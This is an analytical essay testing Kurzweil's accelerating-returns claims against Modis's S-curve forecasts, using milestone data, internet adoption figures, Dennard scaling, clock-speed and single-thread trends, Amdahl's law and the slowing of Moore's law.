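The physicist David LePoire, in *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History*, combines accelerating returns with a ceiling. Let y be the share of the ceiling reached. Accelerating returns give y' = k · y², which reaches infinity in a finite time, and the logistic law gives y' = k · y · (1 − y). LePoire's equation is

y' = k · [y · (1 − y)]²

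The percentage growth rate is k · y · (1 − y)², which rises until y is one third and then falls. Unlike a logistic curve, this curve bends upward at first on a logarithmic chart, as Kurzweil's data do, so an upward bend cannot rule out a ceiling. On LePoire's curve, growth whose percentage rate is still rising could have as little as a factor of three left before the ceiling.

LePoire also divides the large curve into smaller ones. He describes life, humans and civilisation as three phases of about six steps each, with every step roughly three times as fast as the one before. In physics, he counts about seven groups of subfields, and he projects that string theory will be half complete in 2030. He suggests that the number of steps may arise because an opening step of about one sixth is large enough to define a field but small enough to manage. But he concedes that the true reason is unknown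 and that it is unclear whether the pattern will continue. The model shows that acceleration and saturation are compatible, but it does not determine the height of the ceiling.

Long records of other technologies give little support to the idea that improvement saturates early. According to *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), a consistent body of studies finds that technologies improve at roughly constant yearly rates over the long term. S-curves can fit short stretches of this noisy exponential growth but fail over longer ones. For example, the performance of optical lithography, which prints circuits on chips, seemed to flatten for a time and then improved again. The finding concerns envelopes, because the data are record performances for a whole field, not for single companies or product generations.

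The longest-running case is small arms. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019) finds that an index combining several attributes of a weapon grew faster than exponentially over some 800 years, from bows to modern guns. The energy of the arrow or bullet, an obvious measure, follows no such trend. Because the researchers derived the form of the index from the historical data, part of the regularity may come from their choice of formula.

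Modis's chemical elements and Italian railways remain examples of envelopes that levelled off, but they did so because there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so much track. The fractal pattern adds nothing to this explanation. To show that computing will level off soon, a critic would have to identify the finite stock that it is using up.

### When the last component bends

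A theorem by Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, describes what happens when technologies multiply each other's effects. They devised it for AI, with the base model and its trained reasoning as two components, but the mathematics applies to any product of S-curves. It has k components, each with a ceiling of 1, and their midpoints come at times α, 2α, 3α and so on up to kα, with α at least 2:

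f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Before time zero, all the components are growing almost exponentially, and their product grows as e^(kx). Between the first midpoint and the last, the product keeps growing quickly while one component after another levels off. After the last midpoint, the product is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can grow by at most a factor of four.

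The pattern follows from the percentage growth rate, to which a component at level σ contributes 1 − σ. That contribution is nearly 1 when the component is young and nearly 0 when it is mature. With five components, the growth rate starts near 5 and drops by about 1 around each midpoint, so the doubling time lengthens from 0.14 time units at the start to about 0.7 between the last two midpoints. Ge and colleagues describe this as exponential growth with a shrinking base. On a logarithmic chart, the line bends downward well before the end, but on an ordinary chart the same growth can look explosive until the last component bends.

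The theorem fits only part of Kurzweil's picture. Gains from circuit design and processor layout multiply, as he says himself, but transistors replaced tubes, so their speeds don't multiply. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of components, so a ceiling follows from its assumptions. If new components keep arriving, each starting at a factor of 1 and rising to F, growth continues at the average rate given by the envelope formula. Ge and colleagues accept that breakthroughs have been common in AI in the past decade, but they see no guarantee of more, and they say the multiplicative assumption still needs testing.

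### How to keep the reply testable

A defender of the reply can answer any slowdown by promising another paradigm. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* says that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". The envelope formula suggests a way to close some of these loopholes, because it relates the size of a gain, the time it takes and the quantity that grows.

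**What counts as a new paradigm.** Kurzweil defines a paradigm as a method or approach to solving a problem, which could cover almost any improvement. Three of the four transitions between his five paradigms replaced the switching device. The fourth, to integrated circuits, kept the transistor and changed how manufacturers built and connected it. Counting only new devices gives four paradigms, with none since the transistor in 1947, while counting every new chip layout gives dozens. A workable rule would count a change in the device or its construction if it removes the limit that stopped the old method and then brings a large gain of its own, say 100-fold. The rule needs a minimum gain because a long series of ever smaller gains can have a ceiling.

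**How soon a successor must arrive.** To sustain a doubling time of D years, a paradigm that offers an F-fold gain must deliver it within D · log₂ F years. With a doubling every two years, a 100-fold gain can take up to 13 years and a 10,000-fold gain up to 27. A late successor must also make up the lost growth, which is a factor of 32 after ten flat years. Modis's rule for a smooth succession is that the new process should be about 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. This rule suits steps of similar size, but if each ceiling is 100 times the last, a successor at 3% of its ceiling already performs three times as well as the old paradigm ever will. For computing, then, a serious candidate should be more than a laboratory prototype. It should be on sale and close to matching the old technology before progress in the old one stops.

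**The trend must hold on a single, consistent measure.** Kurzweil prefers speed per unit of cost to transistor counts because it captures improvements at every level, from circuits to processor design. But his 2001 projection switches to counting neural-network calculations from 2000 onward. He took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations, a difference equal to about six years of progress. His later chart, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), shows the most computations per second that a constant dollar could buy. A fair test would use one kind of calculation, at constant prices, and would exclude growth that comes from spending more.

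Whether the many-paradigms reply works also depends on the growth rate it is meant to support. A constant doubling time across several paradigms would be enough to answer Modis, but Kurzweil's 2001 dates for machine intelligence need a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the long-term trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart, which would support the reply but not the faster growth of his original law.

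## How have Modis's dated forecasts fared?

Like Kurzweil, Modis made forecasts with dates and numbers, and many can now be checked. His main forecast was that the general pace of change would slow, with turning points as important as the internet starting to come further apart. A singularity would require them to come ever closer together. In 2012 he added forecasts for transistors, internet use and the US economy.

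### The milestone study of 2002

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis took thirteen lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, with 302 dates in total. The lists include the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, one by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and one by Modis himself. He sorted the dates into time bins that get longer towards the past, so that each bin contained one cluster, and turned the clusters into 28 milestones. The first is the big bang, and the last, in 1995, combines the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

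To get from dates to a measure of change, he defined

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone

He reasoned that a milestone matters more if it changes more, or if the world then stays the same for longer. He also assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important. The complexity that a milestone adds, ΔC, then depends only on the gap that follows it, ΔT:

ΔC = I / ΔT

Here I is the importance that all milestones share. A milestone with a 50-year gap after it adds twice as much complexity as one with a 100-year gap. The latest milestone's complexity value can't be calculated until the next one occurs, so 28 milestones give 27 values. The gap from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution was 316 years. The next gaps were 123 years to modern physics, 50 to the milestone that combines nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA, and 45 to the internet.

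Modis fitted two curves to these values, using milestone number in place of calendar time. In the exponential fit, each milestone adds 2.1 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is slightly less than half as long as the last. In the logistic fit, total complexity follows an S-curve, so the complexity added per milestone follows a bell-shaped curve, which peaks at about 1990.

Modis reports a confidence level of 70% for the logistic fit and 30% for the exponential one. Each figure is the chance that random scatter would produce a fit at least as poor if the curve were true, not the chance that the curve is right. Statisticians usually reject a curve only when that figure falls below about 5%, so both curves passed. In the 2012 chapter, Modis calls the slightly better fit a weak argument for the logistic.

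The two curves differ noticeably only at the last gap. The exponential fit puts the internet about 29 years after the milestone of nuclear energy and DNA, while the logistic fit puts it 42 years after, close to the actual 45. However, both milestones come from Modis's own list, because the other twelve lists hardly cover the twentieth century.

Modis made his forecasts by extending the fitted curves. The 2002 table labels its time columns "years from now", but the numbers in them are gaps between successive milestones. The logistic gaps are 38, 45 and 69 years. In the text of the study, Modis adds them up from 2000 to get 2038, 2083 and 2152. In later papers he counts from 1995, the date of the last milestone, as the formula requires, so he expects the next milestone in about 2033. Counted from 1995, the exponential gaps of 13.4, 6.3 and 3.0 years give about 2008, 2015 and 2018. All the later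 exponential gaps add only another two or three years, so an unlimited number of milestones would have arrived by about 2020.

That is 25 years earlier than Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. But Kurzweil used Modis's milestones in his 2005 book as evidence of accelerating change, so a failure of the exponential fit counts against that argument, though not against his forecast for computing, which depends on price-performance.

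### AI arrives between the two dates

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a 2020 update with the same title as the original study, Modis pointed out that all three exponential dates had passed without a new milestone. He took this as confirmation that there was no need for a Singularity, and he kept the logistic date of 2033. His *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2022) raises the number of missing milestones to five. He suggested that the 2033 milestone could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, and that the 2078 milestone could be teleportation or the creation of life.

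A year later, Modis (2023), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, counted AI as the latest milestone and cut the series to the 14 that concern humans. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, dated AI to 2023 and forecast the next milestone for 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, used the same 14 milestones and also expected the next one around 2050.

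| | Logistic fit of 2002 | Exponential fit of 2002 | List of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after the internet (1995) | 38 years | 13 years | 28 years |
| First new milestone | 2033 | 2008 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 | 2050 to 2052 (forecast) |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 | 2085 to 2092 (forecast) |

If AI counts as a milestone, it came about 15 years after the date predicted by the exponential fit and 10 years before the date predicted by the logistic fit, so the logistic fit was closer. It was also closer on the number of milestones, since it implied none by 2023 and the exponential fit implied infinitely many.

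But the early arrival is a more serious problem for the logistic than a ten-year error suggests. The shortest gap on the 2002 curve is 38 years, at its peak. A gap of 28 years means change was about a third faster than the maximum Modis had calculated. It is also the shortest gap in the series, so his own data don't yet show the decline he forecast.

When Modis refitted the curve to the new list, its peak moved from about 1990 in the 2002 fit to about 2015 in the 2025 fits, roughly three quarters of the way from the internet milestone to the AI milestone. He nevertheless writes that the emergence of AI seems to reinforce his earlier conclusion. In 2020 he had cited the absence of any new milestone as support for the same conclusion.

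The ranking of AI against the internet is just as unstable. In the 2023 paper, AI adds somewhat less complexity than the internet, and in the 2025 paper slightly more. The formula gives the internet a value of 1/28, or 0.0357, because AI came 28 years after it. The two 2025 fits give AI 0.0350 and 0.0363. The order therefore depends on whether the next milestone comes 29 or 27 years after AI.

Even a milestone in 2050 would not confirm the decline, because the gap after AI would be about as long as the gap before it. The gaps would clearly lengthen only with the following milestone, which Modis expects between 2085 and 2092. A comparable milestone in the 2030s would be easier to interpret, because it would be the second to arrive well before the date the logistic curve predicts.

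### How far can one trust the milestones?

Modis acknowledges that the choice of events is subjective. He supplied the dates for Boyer's list himself and describes his own list as guesses influenced by the others. One source was an assignment a biology professor posted online for a class. The dates also changed between versions. The domestication of fire, for example, moved from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, which put it before the emergence of *Homo sapiens* instead of after it. Such changes hardly affect the forecasts, because the logistic and exponential curves are almost identical for everything before the Renaissance.

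The recent entries matter much more. The 2025 list draws on three of the old sources, a set of 25 milestones from ChatGPT that Modis checked and edited, and a few suggestions from scientists. Its last milestone is "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", with a single date, 2023. In 2012 Modis mentioned someone who thought Facebook belonged on the list, and he doubted that anyone would remember it in a thousand years. For older milestones, he averaged the dates of the events in a cluster. An average here would probably give an earlier date, closer to the exponential forecast, because social media reached a mass audience well before 2023.

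The result depends even more on the assumption of equal importance. This assumption makes "complexity" the inverse of a gap, so the method doesn't separately measure how much anything changed. Modis defends it by saying that he selected only events that reshaped human development, which should be broadly comparable. They may be, but a factor of two in importance affects the result as much as a factor of two in the gap, and the exponential and logistic forecasts for the gap after the internet differ by a factor of less than three.

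Modis himself raised the problem of recency bias. In the 2012 chapter, he grants that people remember recent events better than distant ones, and that this alone would be enough to explain why milestones crowd together near the present. In the 2025 paper, he answers that events of the highest importance do not fade from memory. He adds that the forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for anyone to have forgotten one. But six milestones have only five gaps between them, which is little data for fitting a logistic curve with three adjustable constants.

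When Modis applied his method to a different list, 13 "critical transitions" chosen by Richard Coren, the peak moved to about 1860. He called this exceptionally good agreement with 1990, given how coarse Coren's list is, though he said it must be partly luck. An uncertainty of about 130 years is much larger than the 25 years between 2008 and 2033.

Independent evidence supports the acceleration itself. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, had serious doubts about how Modis had selected, described and dated his milestones. These doubts eased after a comparison with a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently from different sources. In both lists, the number of milestones per year is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left before a certain date, which is 2029 for Modis's original list and 2027 for Panov's.

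This is the same pattern as Modis's exponential, because if each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, it is also a fixed fraction of the time remaining. Yet Modis's fit puts the end point at about 2020 and Korotayev's puts it at 2029, so even with an agreed pattern the date is uncertain by almost a decade. Korotayev doesn't expect an actual singularity at that point. World population followed the same rule only until the early 1970s. Both lists could share a recency bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence against that bias than against careless selection.

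Modis's 2026 paper is more cautious than the earlier ones. It calls the milestone method a rough indicator and leaves open whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse.

### Internet use

The 2012 forecasts are easier to judge because they concern countable things. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) had found that 68% of people in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world used the internet. He concluded that the boom was over and that significant growth outside the rich countries would have to wait a couple of decades. In the 2012 chapter, he put the rest of the world at 18%, more than double the earlier figure, but still expected it to level off at 33% within ten years. He thought the United States had already reached its ceiling of 72% and that the European Union would level off not much above 67%.

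The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that publishes the official figures, reports in *Statistics* that internet use rose from 60% of the world's population in 2020 to 74% in 2025. ITU (2026) puts it at 76%, or 6.3 billion people. Even if all of the roughly 800 million people in the United States and the European Union were online, at least 55% of people elsewhere were online in 2020, and at least 73% in 2026. The forecast of 33% was too low by a factor of more than two.

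ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) puts internet use at 36% in Africa, the lowest of any region, and 77% in Asia-Pacific. Wang's report for the news agency Xinhua, *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (2026), gives ITU's figures by income as 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Modis's ceiling for the entire rest of the world now fits only its poorest countries. The US ceiling cannot be right either. Americans make up about a quarter of the population of high-income countries, so if they had stayed at 72%, practically everyone in the other rich countries would have to be online for the average to reach 93%.

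Modis qualified his forecast by writing that poorer countries would not stay at 33% forever and that a new S-curve would begin after a decade of slow growth. That slow decade did not occur. The rest of the world went from 18% to at least 55% in the period when he expected it to approach 33%.

### The US economy and energy

Modis compared how well a logistic and an exponential curve fit US gross domestic product (GDP) at constant prices. The logistic fit better, scoring 1,112 on a standard measure of misfit, against 3,250 for the exponential. He criticised Kurzweil for relying on a correlation coefficient, which can be close to 1 even when the data bend away from the curve. Because the logistic was near its midpoint, he forecast that growth would slow progressively from 2013 onward.

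US GDP rose about fourteenfold between 1929 and 2012, or 3.2% a year. A logistic curve that matches that growth and has its midpoint in 2013 grows by 2.0% in 2013 and 1.5% in 2024. Actual growth averaged about 2.5% a year between those two dates, and was slightly higher in 2023 and 2024, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Modis was right that the old exponential no longer held, but the curve's further slowdown has not appeared. However, GDP in 2024 was less than a tenth above the curve, and one long recession could close that gap.

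An older forecast of the world's energy supply was also wrong. In the 1980s, S-curves for the market shares of different fuels indicated that natural gas would gradually replace oil while coal declined. Twenty years later, coal had kept its share at the expense of gas. Modis acknowledges this, but he treats the gap between coal's actual share and its "naturally declining trajectory" as a source of pressure on the energy system, an interpretation under which a miss does not count against the curve.

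### Transistors

The transistor forecast was partly an assumption. Modis constrained the S-curve for transistors per microprocessor to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, which he considered conservative, instead of letting the data determine the date. He gives no figure for the ceiling, but his linear chart, which runs to 2020, ends at 10 billion transistors. His text allows an increase of less than eightfold over the 2012 level. Counting back from Our World in Data's 2021 figure, at a doubling every two years, gives about 2.6 billion for 2012, so the limit would be about 21 billion.

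Our World in Data gives 58.2 billion transistors for 2021, and Nvidia's Rubin of 2026 has 336 billion. Manufacturers now often join two large pieces of silicon in one package, so a fairer comparison between single chips halves both numbers, to 29 billion and 168 billion. Both still exceed Modis's 21 billion, and his date for levelling off has not yet arrived. However, Modis followed Intel's microprocessors, while Rubin is a graphics processor, a type of chip that packs in more transistors. Counting only Intel's processors would be a stricter test.

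Modis also cited a single processor, Intel's Poulson, as evidence that the curve had begun to bend. One chip below the trend is weak evidence, since processors released in the same year differ widely in size. However, Moore and Kurzweil also expected Moore's law to end by about 2020.

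## What stopped growing when Dennard scaling ended?

Transistor counts rose past the limit Modis had predicted, but from about 2005 the extra transistors no longer made a single processor much faster, because Dennard scaling had broken down.

### Dennard's rule, step by step

A processor calculates by switching transistors on and off. The power that each transistor uses is proportional to

C · V² · f

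Here C is the capacitance (the charge that the transistor and its wiring hold per volt), V is the supply voltage, and f is the number of switching cycles per second. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how these quantities change when a transistor's dimensions and voltages decrease by the same factor. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives the calculation for a typical new generation of chips, in which lengths shrink to about 0.7 of their old value.

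A transistor 0.7 times as long and 0.7 times as wide takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Shorter wires cut the capacitance to 0.7 times its old value, and the transistor switches 1.4 times as fast. Lowering the voltage to 0.7 times its old value halves its square. Power per transistor is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching frequency, so it changes by a factor of 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, to about half the old value. Twice as many transistors at half the power give off the same heat per unit of area.

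| Change per generation | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance, C | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared, V² | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Switching frequency, f | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

If the voltage stays constant, the same shrink doubles the heat per unit of area, so after five generations it would be 32 times as high.

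The industry never followed Dennard's scaling rule exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes how chip makers kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing equipment. They could do this because they had changed the circuit design. By the 1980s the largest chips of the older type, nMOS, gave off more than 10 watts, and manufacturers switched to CMOS, which used about a tenth of the power for a similar processor. CMOS dated from 1963, so it was ready when nMOS reached its limit. This fits Kurzweil's many-paradigms reply on a smaller scale, within his fifth paradigm, but no comparable replacement was ready when CMOS reached its own heat limit.

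### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its control voltage exceeds a certain threshold. Below the threshold a little current still leaks through, and this leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage, Vth:

leakage ∝ e^(−Vth / (n · kT/q))

The thermal voltage, kT/q, is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. It depends on temperature and constants of nature, so it doesn't shrink with the transistor. The factor n is 1 for an ideal transistor and somewhat higher for a real one.

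If an ideal transistor has a threshold of 300 millivolts, Dennard's rule would lower it to 210 millivolts in the next generation, which multiplies the leakage by about 32. The generation after that would multiply it by another 11. Designers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. They also had to keep the supply voltage well above it, because a transistor switches slowly when the two are close. Horowitz and colleagues write that with a fixed threshold, changing the supply voltage only trades energy against performance.

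The supply voltage fell slowly, if at all, after the 130-nanometre generation of the early 2000s, and in the fastest processors the slowdown came one generation earlier. By then designers deliberately accepted some leakage. Horowitz and colleagues report that a chip uses the least total power when leakage is about 30% of the power spent on switching, and that any leakage between 20% and 100% of switching power raises total power by less than 10% above that minimum.

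Dennard's paper had noted that not all of the voltages could shrink. This ceiling has better support than the ones Modis fitted to curves or assumed, because it follows from the physics of the device and engineers knew of it thirty years in advance. They could not predict from the physics when they would reach it, because that depended on how fast they lowered the voltage from 5 volts to about 1 volt.

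### Clock speed levels off

Designers used up that room quickly. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues collected data on 790 processors in *CPU DB* and found that clock frequency had risen much faster than transistor speed. The extra gain came mainly from pipelining, which divides each instruction into short stages so that the clock can tick more often. Intel's 80386 of 1985 had two stages, and a later Pentium 4 had more than thirty. If frequency had risen only as fast as transistor speed, processors would have been running at about 500 megahertz by the time of the study.

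Faster clocks produced more heat. Between the 80386 and 2005, power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold. By the calculation of Danowitz and colleagues, it would have risen about 200-fold without savings such as switching off the clock in idle parts of the chip, and those savings had stopped growing. In May 2004 Intel cancelled two processor projects, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of heat, as the computer scientist Moshe Vardi recalls in *Is Moore's Party Over?*

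Slides from NHR PerfLab (2023), a high-performance computing seminar, list clock speeds for six processors. The table's last column shows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 4.5 gigahertz (GHz), a midpoint in mid-2001 and a growth rate of 0.45 a year.

| Year | Processor | Clock speed, GHz | Power, watts | Logistic curve, GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Intel 486 | 0.033 | not given | 0.025 |
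| 1996 | Pentium | 0.2 | 15 | 0.35 |
| 1999 | Pentium III | 1.1 | 33 | 1.1 |
| 2002 | Pentium 4 | 2.5 | 61 | 2.5 |
| 2005 | Pentium 4 | 3.8 | 115 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | AMD Ryzen, 16 cores | 4.5 | 170 | 4.5 |

Clock speed rose 115-fold in the first 15 years and by less than a fifth in the next 18. Of all the series in this dispute, it comes closest to Modis's S-curve, but the good fit depends on a ceiling taken from the 2023 figure. Nobody could have estimated that ceiling from the data in 1999, because growth had just sped up from 35% a year to 76%, even though the inflection point on this curve was only two years away.

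Heat limits clock speed, since transistors could switch faster than processors now make them. Danowitz and colleagues found that transistor speeds kept improving after clock speeds stalled, while designers went back to doing more work in each pipeline stage because long pipelines waste energy. Since 2008, Intel's processors have been able to exceed their normal speed briefly, until they get too warm. One eight-core model normally runs at 2.8 GHz but can reach 5.1 GHz in short bursts.

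### Single-thread performance grows more slowly

A processor can become faster at a constant clock speed if it completes more instructions per cycle. In the opening chapter of *Computer Architecture*, the standard textbook on processor design, Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025) chart the performance of the fastest machines since 1978, as measured by SPEC, a set of standard test programs. The doubling times below follow from their growth rates.

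| Period | Growth in clock speed per year | Growth in performance per year | Doubling time of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | under 15% | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | almost 40% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | about 0% | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | about 0%, bursts 2% | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | about 0%, bursts 2% | 9% | 8.0 years |

If performance had kept growing 52% a year, it would have risen about 2,850-fold between 2003 and 2022. At the rates in the table it rose about 15-fold, so the fastest processors of 2022 were roughly 190 times slower than they would have been on the old trend.

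The last row corrects a lower figure that is still in circulation. The previous edition of the textbook, whose chart appears in Florida State University's *Concepts Introduced in Chapter 1*, put growth since 2015 at 3.5% a year, a doubling every 20 years. That estimate rested on only a few years of data, and the chart included no results from the 2017 version of the test. With data up to 2022, the rate is 9%. A forecaster who took the 3.5% as the flat top of an S-curve would have mistaken a short slowdown for a lasting one.

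The newer chart does not look logistic. Growth slowed sharply, but it continued for longer than a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling allows. On such a curve, the percentage growth rate is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling. If 52% was the rate without any limit, the 23% rate around 2007 implies that performance had reached about 51% of its ceiling, and the 9% rate around 2018 implies about 79%. Performance could then have risen only 1.6-fold between those dates, but it rose almost fivefold. Assuming a higher initial rate makes the fit worse.

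However, the chart overstates what a single core achieved. Since 2007 the best scores have relied on compilers that spread the work over several cores, and the chips in the chart typically have up to eight. Hennessy and colleagues acknowledge that this makes one core's speed hard to gauge. Pure single-thread performance could therefore be closer to a ceiling than the table suggests.

Some of the improvement is real. Shape of Code's *cpu frequency not relevant to spec benchmark performance* (2025) finds that integer test scores kept rising in results for 9,161 processors from 2017 to 2024. It suggests that the causes were larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip), faster main memory and better branch prediction (guessing which instructions the processor will need next). Rupp credits earlier gains to careful power management and short bursts of higher clock speed.

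### Why more cores were only a partial cure

After 2004, chip makers put their extra transistors into additional cores. Two slower cores can do more work per watt than one fast core, because a lower clock speed permits a lower voltage. Cutting both by 15% reduces a core's switching power to 0.85³, or 61%, of its original level. Two such cores can do 1.7 times the work of one full-speed core using 1.23 times the power.

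In the data of Danowitz and colleagues, a core's performance rises with its number of transistors to the power of 0.37, so doubling the transistors in one core adds only about 29%. Using the extra transistors for a second core can add up to 100%, but only if the program can use both cores at once.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave the rule for how much a program gains. Let f be the share of the running time that can be divided among n cores, while the rest must run in sequence:

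speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel, adding cores cannot speed it up by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f). A program that is 95% parallel can run at most 20 times as fast as it does on one core.

| Cores | 90% parallel | 95% parallel | 99% parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| 64 | 8.8 | 15.4 | 39 |
| 1,024 | 9.9 | 19.6 | 91 |
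| No limit | 10 | 20 | 100 |

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a program on n cores when a fraction f of its work can run in parallel. If the number of cores grows exponentially, as n = e^(at), the speed-up follows an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 1/(1 − f) and a midpoint at f/(1 − f) cores. A 95% parallel program has a ceiling of 20 and reaches its midpoint, a tenfold speed-up, at 19 cores. After that, each doubling of cores closes less than half of the remaining gap. This is a rare case in which the logistic law follows from the mechanism and the ceiling is known in advance. But the ceiling applies to one program with a fixed amount of sequential work, and rewriting the program or giving it a larger problem can raise f and therefore the ceiling.

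Even programs that suit many cores lose efficiency. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026), a study of the newest SPEC tests, ran the ones that scale best on a machine with 144 cores. On average, they ran 34.8 times as fast with 40 threads (parallel streams of instructions) and 82.1 times as fast with 144. By Amdahl's formula, a sequential share of just 0.5% would explain the second figure, although delays in sharing data and memory have the same effect. Many ordinary programs do far worse. According to *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026), several integer tests in the new suite remain largely serial because their algorithms are hard to divide or because no suitable parallel workload met the suite's requirements.

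Extra cores also have to share limited power. Hennessy (2019) argues in *The End of Moore's Law, CPUs (as we know them)* that energy use grows with the number of active cores, so adding cores is justified only if performance grows just as fast, which Amdahl's law makes highly unlikely. If 1% of the work is sequential, 64 cores are only 39 times as fast as one. If all 64 draw full power throughout, almost 40% of the energy is wasted.

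Heat can also prevent a chip from using all its cores at once. If voltage and clock speed both stay constant, each generation fits twice as many transistors in the same area, with 0.7 times the capacitance per transistor, so power per unit of area rises 1.4-fold. With unchanged cooling, about 70% of the chip can run at full speed after one generation, half after two and a quarter after four. Engineers call the part that must stay off "dark silicon". Designers can also slow the whole chip down or fill the space with memory, which switches less often.

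In 2011 H. Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues used this limit to forecast the end of gains from multicore chips. According to Vardi's summary, they expected that even highly parallel programs might gain less than 20% per generation. That was far too pessimistic for AI. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as its 2016 P100, whereas five generations of 20% gains would have made it only 2.5 times as fast. Part of the difference comes from accelerators, which use their power on a narrower range of work.

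The power limit has also risen. The 80386 used about 2 watts. A recent Intel server processor uses 270, which produces close to the most heat that air can remove from a chip of its size. Hennessy and colleagues write that processors had been stuck near this limit for almost a decade, but Intel and Nvidia have since announced chips that use nearly 1,000 watts and need liquid cooling. A chart of chip power that ended a few years ago would have looked like an S-curve that had leveled off.

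### The later slowing of Moore's law

Transistors kept shrinking after Dennard scaling ended. Danowitz and colleagues found that new manufacturing generations came slightly faster from the 90-nanometre generation onward, about every two years instead of every two to three. The gaps grew longer only later. The industry's shared roadmap, which had set out the coming generations for 25 years, ended about a decade ago.

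How much Moore's law has slowed depends on which chips one counts. Hennessy and colleagues start with a 1.17-billion-transistor Intel processor from the 2010 edition of their book. They calculate that if transistor counts had doubled every two years, a 2022 processor would have had about 106 billion. Apple's M2 has 20 billion, so they conclude that the industry had fallen short by a factor of five. Over the 13 years their calculation implies, the increase from 1.17 billion to 20 billion is equivalent to doubling every 3.2 years.

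The M2 is a weak measure, however, because Apple designed it for laptops and tablets, and much larger processors were on sale at the time. The same objection applies to Modis's use of one Intel chip, Poulson. Our World in Data's figure of 58.2 billion transistors for 2021 is still on the two-year trend. Transistor counts per chip therefore show at most slower growth, with no visible ceiling. But bigger chips, or several pieces of silicon in one package, do not prove that transistors are still shrinking at the old rate.

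Main memory gives a cleaner comparison because its chips are standard products. Their capacity used to quadruple every three years. Chips with 8 gigabits were on sale in 2014, and 16-gigabit chips followed in 2019 and 24-gigabit chips in 2023. The next target is 32 gigabits, so quadrupling from 8 gigabits will take at least ten years. Growth fell from about 59% a year to 15% between 2014 and 2019, then to 11% between 2019 and 2023. This is a severe slowdown, but the last two rates are too close together to indicate a ceiling just above the present level.

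In recent generations, the cells of SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for their caches, have shrunk much less than the circuits that do the calculating. This limits the whole chip much as sequential work limits a parallel program. Hennessy reports that cache takes up 33% of one Intel core. If the rest of the core halves in area and the cache doesn't shrink, the new core takes up 67% of the old area, so manufacturers can fit 1.5 times as many cores in the same space instead of twice as many. After a second such generation, the cache fills two thirds of the core. However small the other circuits become, the number of cores in a given area can't rise more than threefold unless designers reduce the cache or move it elsewhere.

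According to Hennessy, the fall in cost per transistor has slowed more than the growth in density because chip factories have become so expensive. Cost per transistor is the cost of processing a wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new generation doubles that number but makes the wafer 1.5 times as expensive, each transistor becomes 25% cheaper instead of 50%. If the wafer costs twice as much, the saving disappears. Moore's 1965 paper was about this saving, and Kurzweil's price-performance also depends on it. Without it, a dollar buys more computing only if designers get more calculations out of each transistor.

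## How much of the loss did parallel and specialised chips make good?

For neural networks, specialised chips have more than made good the loss. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says that the peak speed at which one Nvidia chip runs a trained network rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. At the old rate of 52% a year, single processors would have gained about 150-fold in that time. But much of the 5,000-fold gain comes from using less precise numbers. Nvidia's 2012 chip used 32-bit arithmetic for this work. According to Nvidia's specifications, speed in that format rose from 3.94 trillion calculations a second on that chip to 130 trillion on the 2026 Rubin chip. That is a 33-fold gain in 14 years, less than a tenth of what the old rate would have given.

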